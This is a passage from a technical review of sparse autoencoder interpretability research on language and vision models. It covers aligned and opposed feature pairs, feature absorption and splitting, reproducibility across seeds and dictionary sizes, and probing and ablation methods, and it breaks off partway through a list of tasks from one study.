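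Alignment is therefore most common among the features that analysts see most often. Even in dictionaries with thousands of features, the ten most frequent supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. Dominant features were also slightly harder to describe. Given a written explanation of a feature, a language model ranked three examples correctly by activation 61.8% of the time for the top quartile and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would be correct 17% of the time.

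In SAEs with a standard ReLU, an average of about 20 of the 100 most dominant features had an aligned partner, and these features formed an average of 296 aligned pairs. Twenty features can form only 190 pairs, so some SAEs must contain much larger clusters than others.

Among dominant features, aligned pairs also had less similar encoders, with an average cosine of 0.43 compared with 0.66 for aligned pairs elsewhere in the dictionary. To see whether features with different encoders also fired at different positions, Zhang and Wang sorted a sample of aligned pairs by how their firings overlapped. They classed a pair as firing apart if the positions where both features fired made up at most 10% of the positions where either fired, and at most 20% of the positions where each one fired. In a nested pair, at least 80% of one feature's firings coincided with the other's, but at most 60% of the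 other's coincided with the first's. In a nearly identical pair, at least 80% of each feature's firings coincided with the other's. For comparison, they matched some aligned pairs with pairs that fired about as often but had decoder cosines below 0.3.

| Firing pattern | Unaligned, matched | Aligned, matched | All aligned pairs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 80.0% | 21.6% | 21.5% (17.6–25.6) |
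| Nested | 1.2% | 16.1% | 15.3% (11.5–19.3) |
| Nearly identical | 2.1% | 27.4% | 29.9% (25.1–34.9) |
| Partial overlap | 16.7% | 34.9% | 33.3% (28.8–37.8) |

Sparse features rarely fire together, so most unaligned pairs fire on separate inputs. Firing on separate inputs is therefore no evidence that two features share a variable. Aligned pairs do this much less often than unaligned pairs, and they are far more likely to be nested or nearly identical.

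The nearly identical pairs are surprising because sparsity methods usually favour merging such features. However, one feature can replace two only if their activations stay in a fixed ratio. Two features can fire on the same inputs without meeting this condition, so some of the 29.9% may be joint representations rather than duplicates.

Zhang and Wang associate nesting with absorption. Partial absorption can leave a pair nested, because the general feature still fires on the specific feature's inputs, but more weakly. Under complete absorption, the pair would count among those that fire apart, because the general feature never fires when the specific one does. In the simplest case, a completely absorbed pair has a decoder cosine of 0.71, just above the threshold, so the 21.5% may include absorbed pairs as well as shards.

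A separate search for shards also required the two encoders in a pair to be clearly different, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.40. Only 2.6% to 3.8% of aligned pairs qualified, depending on how many features were active in the SAE, but 30% to 56% of the SAEs had at least one such pair.

### Whether features that fire apart belong together

For the aligned pairs that fired apart, Zhang and Wang asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to compare the contexts in which each feature fired. They did not tell the model which pairs were aligned, and they had it judge every pair twice, with the order of the features reversed the second time. In both judgments, it described the features as different subclasses of one category for 15.8% of the aligned pairs and 3.3% of the unaligned controls. For more than half of the pairs in each set, it did not have enough evidence to judge. Without those pairs,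 the shares are about 33% and 8%.

In a smaller set of aligned pairs matched to the controls, the share was 13.3%. The percentages could come from as few as 30 pairs in each group, which would mean four aligned pairs against one control pair, so the difference could be unreliable.

One pair that passed comes from an SAE for Pythia-160M, where one feature fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, and they never fired on the same token in a fresh sample of text. Another pair, in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, responds to "is" and "was". Placing two features in one category, such as third-person pronouns, is a judgement about English grammar. It doesn't establish whether the network has a single variable for the category or separate variables whose directions overlap because the words behave alike.

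The clearest evidence about what causes aligned decoders comes from synthetic data. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on made-up variables, and only 81 of the 18.6 million feature pairs had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more. Training an SAE therefore does not produce aligned decoders on every kind of data. Some property of language models' activations makes aligned decoders more likely, perhaps overlapping directions in the network or relations between variables that the synthetic data lacked.

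### The determiner features and the injection test

Zhang and Wang looked more closely at one candidate for sharding, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" in an SAE for Pythia-160M. The SAE has 65,536 features, of which 80 are active on each token. In a sample of 192 passages of up to 128 tokens, the two features fired together at 7 positions, which is 2% of the positions where either fired. Unrelated features would fire together at only one or two positions by chance, so an Ising coupling between these two would probably be positive, unlike the negative couplings expected between tiles.

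The researchers then tested whether the two decoder directions have the same effect on the network. Removing the features would not have allowed a direct comparison, because the two are seldom active together. Instead, they injected each direction into the activations at positions where neither feature was firing:

1. They wrote 20 unfinished phrases, such as "Every project needs a clear", and kept the 18 on which both features were silent at the last word.
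2. At that word, they added one decoder direction to the layer's activations, scaled to 5% of the activations' typical length.
3. They ran the rest of the network and measured the change in the logit of "aim", the score that determines how likely the network is to predict that word next.
4. They repeated this with two control features that fired about equally often but had very different decoder directions.

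The direction for "the" raised the logit of "aim" by 0.556 on average, with increases on 15 of the 18 phrases. The direction for possessives raised it by 0.611 on average, with increases on 16 phrases. On average, the two directions raised the logit by 0.472 more than the controls did, with a 95% interval of 0.347 to 0.597. The logit changes from the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.943 across the phrases.

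The cosine is weaker evidence than it appears, because two lists of mostly positive numbers have a high cosine even if they do not rise and fall together. It also covers only one possible next word, which the researchers chose after an exploratory search, not the network's whole output. The comparison with the controls is better evidence that the two directions share an effect.

The geometry alone made some shared effect likely. The two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, so 87% of each direction's squared length lies along the line midway between them. Any later computation that responds to this common part will respond to both.

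The result therefore fits two accounts. The network may have one variable for an approaching noun phrase, which the SAE divided by context, or it may have separate variables for "the" and for possessives that both make a noun more likely. To distinguish these accounts, an experimenter would have to test the remaining 13%, where the directions differ. If later layers made no use of it across a wide range of outputs, the case for a single variable would be much stronger.

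### Opposed pairs among densely firing features

A threshold of 0.7 on the decoder cosine misses features that point in opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that such pairs are common among dense features, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. For each feature $i$, they calculated

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\big(\cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\big)$$

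which is close to 1 if some other feature has nearly the opposite encoder and nearly the opposite decoder. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but the researchers did not find any. Most features that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

Such a pair represents a single line. One feature covers the values above some midpoint and the other covers those below it, as in the synthetic tests with signed variables. Adding the two activations gives only the distance from the midpoint, so an analyst has to subtract one from the other to recover the variable.

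Several pairs of dense features track quantities relevant to every token, which would explain why they fire so often. Some dense features track a token's position within its sentence or paragraph. One pair in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B correlates strongly with the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction.

Other pairs seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, one feature of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the network uses the pair's shared direction to track which topic is active, and that the topics change from text to text. They could not rule out that the pair represents a general property that is hard to name. Even a pair that clearly shares one direction may therefore not represent a single concept.

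In layer 25, Sun and colleagues also found groups of features that raise or lower the probability that the next token starts with a particular letter. For example, one feature for C affects a broad set of short tokens and fires on 14% of tokens, while a feature for longer tokens beginning with "cu" fires on 0.6%. The dictionary therefore contains both broad and narrow features for the same letter, which they attribute to splitting, possibly driven by how often the letter combinations occur.

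To test whether dense features are a flaw of SAE training, as researchers had suspected, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the network's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the dense features returned. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

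If training produced dense features regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in the remaining activations. The experiment is therefore evidence that the frequent activity in this subspace comes from the network, while each line is split into two features because feature activations cannot be negative. It does not show that each pair matches a variable in the network. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features and think that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Because dense features often fire together, an SAE could also reconstruct the same subspace from directions that do not match the network's own.

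## What survives when the dictionary is retrained

Sun and colleagues altered the network's activations and retrained an SAE on them to find out where dense features come from. Researchers can also keep the activations fixed and vary the SAE's random seed, dictionary size or training objective. If a group of features appears in only some of these runs, at least its exact form comes from the SAE. A group that keeps reappearing is more likely to reflect something in the network.

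Comparing features across retrained SAEs can mislead in both directions. Absorption lowers the training loss, so it can appear with every seed even when the network represents the variables separately. A feature that recurs across seeds is therefore not an accident of initialisation, but it may still be a systematic effect of the training method, so width and objective have to vary too. Two SAEs can also divide the same circle of weekdays differently and share no features, even though the network does represent the circle.

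### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) showed that SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features when only the random seed differs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by measuring how often each feature reappears across seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. Every SAE saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights.

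They took one SAE as the reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\; d_i \cdot d_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the reference SAE, $d_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in the $k$-th other SAE, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 SAEs has a reappearance probability of 0.8. Two features can share a counterpart under this rule, but requiring one-to-one matches gave almost the same results.

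The mean was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Roughly half (45% to 52% in different sets of runs) reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. Another 8% to 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the other SAEs. With more training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even at 10 billion training tokens.

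As a control, an SAE was also trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its features recurred across seeds, so SAE training does not produce recurring features from just any activations. Some of its features still got high scores for their automatically written explanations, so in this case recurrence across seeds distinguished the trained network from the random one, but plausible explanations could not.

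### What the unstable features do

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Typical explanations for unstable features described spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while those for stable features described phrases such as "so as to" or topics such as health. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart 88% of the time from the explanations alone.

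To compare the importance of stable and unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero, always removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Stable features fire more often individually, but at this ratio the unstable features removed would together fire about 1.6 times as often as the stable ones. Removing the unstable features still only slightly affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable features did much more damage.

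Some features may be unstable partly because they hardly change the reconstruction error. Training then only weakly favors one direction for such a feature over another, so the initial weights matter more. Analysts have reason to be cautious about an unstable feature, because another run would probably not contain it and removing it would probably change little.

### Subspaces that recur when their features do not

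Unstable features could still be different descriptions of the same part of the network. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues first estimated the effective rank of the features' decoder directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions they span. They calculated it by applying the entropy count described earlier to the singular values of the matrix of these directions. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions.

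They then checked whether different seeds used the same subspace. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE worked about equally well on another, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67 to 0.73. If one feature in ten is unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score 0.18.

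Any two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 132 dimensions, so some overlap is inevitable. The comparison with each SAE's own main directions and the classifier's transfer are stronger evidence, because chance overlap would not make one SAE's directions nearly as good as another's own. The results fit the rotational ambiguity described earlier, in which different runs learn the same subspace but different directions within it.

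A synthetic test shows that a crowded subspace is enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 variables, each with its own direction. Of these directions, 80 were unrestricted and 20 were confined to one plane. Each input was the sum of eight directions. Across seeds, the SAEs almost always recovered the 80 unrestricted directions, but the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace spanned by those features was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

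If the matching threshold was again 0.7, rotation within the plane cannot fully explain that result. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so four evenly spaced features would match every direction in the plane. The learned features must also have pointed partly out of the plane or left some of it uncovered. In several hundred dimensions, a random rotation leaves hardly any pair above the threshold, so rotation is a more plausible explanation for GPT-2 than for the toy model.

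The individual directions could also be partly recovered from the synthetic data. On inputs where exactly one unstable feature fired, Gerasimov and colleagues added its contribution back to the reconstruction error and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's features were, so the SAE had failed to separate variables that could be distinguished from the data. The method requires the number of variables to be specified in advance, though, and keeping the new directions while retraining the encoder did not improve the reconstruction. They regard the toy model as evidence for one possible mechanism and do not claim that this mechanism produces every unstable feature in language models.

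The share of unstable features also depends on the network, the layer and the dictionary size. The table shows the shares of stable and unstable features for TopK SAEs.

| Network and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% / 22% | 36% / 16% | 39% / 9% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% / 3% | 47% / 4% | 43% / 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% / 14% | 56% / 11% | 63% / 5% |
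| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% / 6% | 57% / 10% | 32% / 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% / 1% | 63% / 1% | 51% / 2% |

Wider dictionaries are not consistently less stable. In the Gemma layer, the share of stable features falls from 68% to 51% as the dictionary widens, but their number triples, from about 11,000 to 33,000.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

A larger SAE may add new information or just divide up what a smaller one already contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching to test this. They add one feature from a larger SAE to the reconstruction of a smaller one. If the error falls, the feature supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already contained the same information, and the reconstruction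 now includes it twice.

A feature's highest decoder cosine with any feature in the smaller dictionary predicted fairly well whether it would reduce or increase the error. In SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, features below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and features above it tended to increase it. By this criterion, 657 of the features in a dictionary of 1,536 were novel compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have cosines of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so the threshold is not the same for every SAE.

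Overlapping features have to replace their counterparts rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features across the two dictionaries whose cosine similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each connected set as a whole. By adding novel features and swapping overlapping sets, they could move gradually from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288. Both additions and swaps reduced the error on average, and swaps also reduced the number of active features.

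Some of these sets were ordinary splits. In others, a feature in the larger dictionary resembled several features in the smaller one, which splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent a blue square with two of six features, one for the colour and one for the shape. A larger one may have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time and "blue" is distributed over three of them.

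To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features and the meta-SAE had 2,304, with about four active for each direction. For example, the meta-SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the explanations of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

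The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its parts don't capture everything in many of the features. The parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with those features made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This suggests that larger dictionaries often combine what smaller ones represent separately. But decoder directions alone cannot show whether the SAE or the network combined them. Absorption in the SAE would put the "scientist" direction into the Einstein feature, but the network might also build its own Einstein vector from such parts, as in Bushnaq's elephant example.

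Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be broken down further. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. They are unsure whether such a set exists at all.

### General features that return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such units do exist. They suppose that a network's activations are sparse sums of a fixed list of atomic features, and prove that larger dictionaries recover more of the list, starting with the most frequent. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

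$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the atom is active, $p_{(j)}$ is that of the $j$-th most frequent atom, and $C$ is a constant. The dictionary must have an appropriate sparsity, and each atom must sometimes occur without any given other one. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of rank, it covers on the order of $\sqrt m$ atoms, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 if we ignore constants.

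Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on text embeddings from two large models. About 73% of the features in one 4,096-feature dictionary, and 69% in the other, had a counterpart with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, who looked for features in a larger dictionary that the smaller one lacked, because a larger dictionary can add thousands of new features and still keep most of the old ones.

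However, the threshold of 0.7 may overstate persistence because a completely absorbed pair can reach it, so a "match" may contain the old direction without firing on the same inputs. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, a majority of the features (60% and 66%) still persisted.

They also trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features had matches in an SAE trained on another collection, depending on the pair. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Similarity between the texts therefore does not account for most of the shared features.

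Their results on splitting are more surprising. In one series of SAEs, they tracked the feature that best detected words starting with "a" and measured the proportion of words it detected for each of several two-letter beginnings.

| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

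In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired instead on most of these cases, and their decoders contained part of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary had both specific features and a general one that fired on nearly all the words. So a variable that looks distributed at one width can have its own feature at a larger width.

Whether a general feature survives seems to depend more on the number of active features than on the dictionary's width. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active features in the smaller dictionaries and up to 128 in the largest. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the general feature no longer disappeared. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues stitched used about 35 to 44 active features at every width, which may have made general features less likely to fire alongside specific ones.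 The two studies also examined different kinds of activations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Matching one feature to several

A similarity threshold can only report that two features match or don't. It cannot report that one feature corresponds to half of another. Suvorikova and colleagues do this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Each feature gets a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and moving mass between two features costs more the less they fire together:

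$$c_{ij} = 2\,(1 - s_{\text{act}}(i,j))$$

A transport plan $P$ states how much mass goes from feature $i$ in the first dictionary to feature $j$ in the second. It has to use up each feature's mass $a_i$ in the first and supply exactly the mass $b_j$ in the second. Among all such plans, the method takes the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,c_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \ln \frac{P_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

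The second term spreads the mass over more pairs, with $\varepsilon$ controlling by how much, and makes the solution unique and quick to compute.

The method can match splits that a fixed similarity threshold would miss. If a broad feature splits into four equal parts, the plan assigns a quarter of the feature's mass to each, so together they account for the whole feature.

Absorption gives a different pattern. In the earlier toy data, the general variable occurs on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. In the faithful dictionary, the general feature has 83% of the mass and the specific feature has 17%. In the absorbing dictionary, the general feature fires on only 20% of inputs and has 67% of the mass, while the absorbing feature fires at 1.41 and has 33%. The optimal plan moves four fifths of the faithful general feature's mass to the absorbing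 dictionary's general feature. It moves the remaining fifth, along with all of the specific feature's mass, to the absorbing feature, which therefore receives half its mass from each variable.

These fractions are exact only when the two dictionaries contain no other features. In a full dictionary, the transport plan divides the same mass among all features, so a closer match elsewhere can change the plan.

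Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to SAEs with 64 features for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. Two SAEs with different seeds each had a feature that fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan assigned 98.75% of the first feature's mass to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's mass. The second feature had about 1.8 times the mass of the first and received the rest of its mass from other features. The second SAE may have combined into one feature what the first SAE split across several, but the plan does not show that the two features mean the same thing or have the same effect on the network.

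The results also depend on the text. For the TinyStories-1M SAEs, the average transport cost was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it did not appear consistently in larger models.

In SAEs for three larger models, disagreement between seeds was concentrated in features with little activity. The most active features, which made up half of the total mass, accounted for 16% to 29% of the transport cost, while the least active, which made up a tenth of the mass, accounted for 28% to 40%. This agrees with the GPT-2 finding that unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction, although one comparison used activations and the other used decoder directions.

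### Training for stability, and its cost

If some of the variation between dictionaries comes from the training objective, a different objective might reduce it. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several objectives on the same GPT-2 layer, using dictionaries with 16,384 features each. One objective, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct activations at several values of $k$.

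| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 produced by far the most reproducible features but the largest reconstruction error. Its stability fits the earlier argument that an L1 penalty leaves fewer rotations tied than a TopK limit. However, L1 rewards absorption, so its features may recur because the same absorption errors occur in every run. JumpReLU offers a better compromise. With 93 active features, it explained as much variance as TopK did with 80 and had a third as many unstable features.

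TopK SAEs were less stable when more features were active, although a larger $k$ helped general features survive in the experiments by Peng and colleagues. The best $k$ for preserving general features may therefore not be the best for reproducibility.

Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. This made the features more stable but the reconstruction much worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

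Combining several SAEs avoided most of the loss in reconstruction quality. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After a short period of further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its feature explanations scored slightly higher on average (0.85 versus 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests that ablate selected features. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs first, though a modest number was enough. During the further training, some features moved towards directions that recur less often, so the less reproducible directions seem to help with reconstruction.

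Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) changed a more basic assumption in their study of image models, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and produces an activation vector for each. An ordinary SAE treats these patches as independent, so, as the paper notes, shuffling them does not change the loss. As with shards in language models, the sparsity penalty then does not favor one feature that covers a whole lawn over two that each cover scattered pieces of it.

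Their alternative, SPATIAL-SAE, divides the feature activations of each patch into a smooth part $s_i$, which it predicts from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for details such as edges. It adds a penalty on differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches,

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of their connection and $\mu$ controls the penalty. A second term discourages the local part from varying smoothly.

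Mencattini and colleagues tested it on DINOv2, a vision model, using images with labelled regions. For each label, they found the feature that detected it best and expressed that feature's F1 score as a percentage of the score of a linear classifier trained on the activations. For TopK SAEs, the average rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A measure of how well activations followed the boundaries of labelled regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures also improved for the other three types of SAE they tried.

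The better detection of labelled objects is the more convincing result, because the second measure is close to what the penalty trains for. Both kinds of SAE used the same network, so the better detection shows that the network did not force all of the fragmentation. However, SPATIAL-SAE reconstructed less accurately than the ordinary SAE, with a fraction of variance explained that was 0.11 lower for the smoothest variation across the image and 0.37 lower for the finest. Some of what SPATIAL-SAE leaves out could be local information that the network uses.

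On synthetic images with known concepts, SPATIAL-SAE recovered the true directions better than an ordinary SAE in 86% to 100% of matched runs, depending on the type of SAE. Turning on the penalty in an otherwise identical model improved the detection of active concepts by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the two-part design alone does not explain the gain. Reconstruction was worse in every run for three types but better in every run for JumpReLU, which suggests that the method need not worsen reconstruction. The images had smooth regions by design, which favours the method. Mencattini and colleagues also cite earlier work that similarly criticises language-model SAEs for a training objective that ignores token order.

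## Reading from and intervening on one feature or a whole group

Analysts use SAE features to detect a variable, remove it from the network's computation, or strengthen it. A group of features usually detects the variable better than its best member does when the members cover different cases. Removing or strengthening the variable is more complicated because the effects also depend on how later layers combine the members' contributions.

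### Detecting a variable with k features

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a labelled property. A k-sparse probe uses only a set $S$ of $k$ neurons or SAE features:

$$p(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x) + b\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. A plain sum gives every feature a weight of 1, so the analyst only has to choose the threshold. To choose the features, Chanin and colleagues first train a probe on the whole dictionary with an L1 penalty on its weights. They then keep the $k$ features with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone.

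They applied this to the first letter of a word, where the correct label is never in doubt, using public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. No SAE had single features that detected the letters as well as a probe trained on the full activations did. In SAEs with few active features per token, the best feature for a letter was rarely wrong when it fired but missed many words that start with that letter. In SAEs with many active features per token, it caught more of these words but also fired on wrong ones.

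The F1 score for "L", which has the separate lowercase and uppercase features mentioned earlier, rose clearly from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$, but the score for "N" hardly changed. Splits like the one for "L" typically raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever one more feature raises the score by more than 0.03.

If a feature never fires on the wrong letter and covers a share $r$ of the right cases, its F1 score is $2r/(1+r)$. If a second feature then covers all the remaining cases, a rise of 0.05 to 0.1 in F1 means that it added between 10% and 18% of the right cases. To pass the threshold of 0.03, it has to add about 6%. A feature for a single word such as "short" adds much less, so this count misses absorption even when many words are affected.

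Absorption also shows why a trained weighted sum can differ from a plain one. In the earlier example, from a layer 3 SAE, the main "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short" but still has an F1 score of 0.81. The feature for "short" has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on other words. If the main feature has an activation of 1 and a cosine of 0.6, it contributes $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$ of the variable, and the "short" feature contributes $5 \times 0.12 = 0.6$. The weighted sum is therefore the same for "short" as for another S word, while the plain sum is 5 for "short" and 1 for the other word. Either sum can detect the letter, but only the weighted one measures how strongly the network represents it.

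A trained probe can give weight to any feature that helps predict the label. In the earlier example of clothes and fabric, a probe for the colour of clothes could give weight to the fabric feature simply because it usually fires with the clothes feature. A better score with more features therefore does not prove that the features represent the same variable.

### Measuring absorption in language models

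Because k-sparse probing misses absorption, Chanin and colleagues measure it separately, using ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero:

1. Find the features that detect a letter with a k-sparse probe.
2. Collect the tokens on which none of these features fires although the probe on the full activations recognises the letter, and sample 200 of them if there are more.
3. Estimate how ablating each remaining feature would change the model's answer when it has to name the letter. The measure is the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25.
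4. Count the token as absorbed if one feature's ablation lowers this measure by at least 1.0 more than any other's, and that feature has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the full probe recognises correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B, their own L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs for the Llama model. In the Gemma SAEs, the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features, as expected from the sparsity penalty.

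The true absorption rate is probably higher. The method counts a token only if none of the general features activate and a single feature has by far the largest effect, so it misses partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the network has copied the letter to the position where it produces the answer, so ablating features on the original word has little effect.

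Ablating the feature for the word "short" reduced the model's ability to name its first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's decoder direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. One ablation gave a clear answer in this case because no other feature supplied the letter on that token.

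### Why removing one feature can change nothing

The result is less clear when several features contribute to the same variable on the same input. Suppose features A, B and C contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to a variable, and the network shows some behaviour only if the total reaches a threshold. The table gives the outcome for thresholds of 0.8 and 1.3.

| Features removed | Total left | Behaviour at threshold 0.8 | Behaviour at threshold 1.3 |
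|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| B | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| C | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| Any two | 0.4 to 0.6 | No | No |
| All three | 0 | No | No |

With the lower threshold, an experimenter who removes one feature at a time would conclude that none of them matters, although the behaviour depends entirely on the group. With the higher threshold, each feature appears responsible for the whole behaviour. If the later layers instead respond in proportion to the total, removing the three features separately has effects of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Single ablations therefore understate a group's effect only when the network has more of the variable than it needs, or when the experimenter measures a yes-or-no outcome. Measuring logits can reveal effects that don't show up in accuracy.

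When the features in a group fire on different inputs, as in the coffee group, removing one deletes the whole variable on the inputs where that feature fires, but an average over all inputs can hide this.

*Many Are My Names* gives two reasons for not relying on ablation in its study of personas. Other features may carry the same information, and the network may be able to recover it from another token. In a preliminary check, reported without numbers, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers had linked to it. This could also happen if the feature fires whenever the behaviour occurs but does not contribute to it. Ablating the suspected group of features together would help to distinguish this possibility from redundancy.

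### Removing a whole set at once

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, carried out joint ablations of this kind. They used three SAEs with 65,536 features each, trained on the output of layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and four tasks that the model has to work out from its prompt:

- **Copying:** find an earlier occurrence of a sequence of random words and give the word that followed it.
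- **Labels:** give the label that the prompt assigned to certain trigger words, ignoring the distractors around them.
- **Rules:** complete a rule about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- **Translation:** translate a word in the format of the preceding examples.

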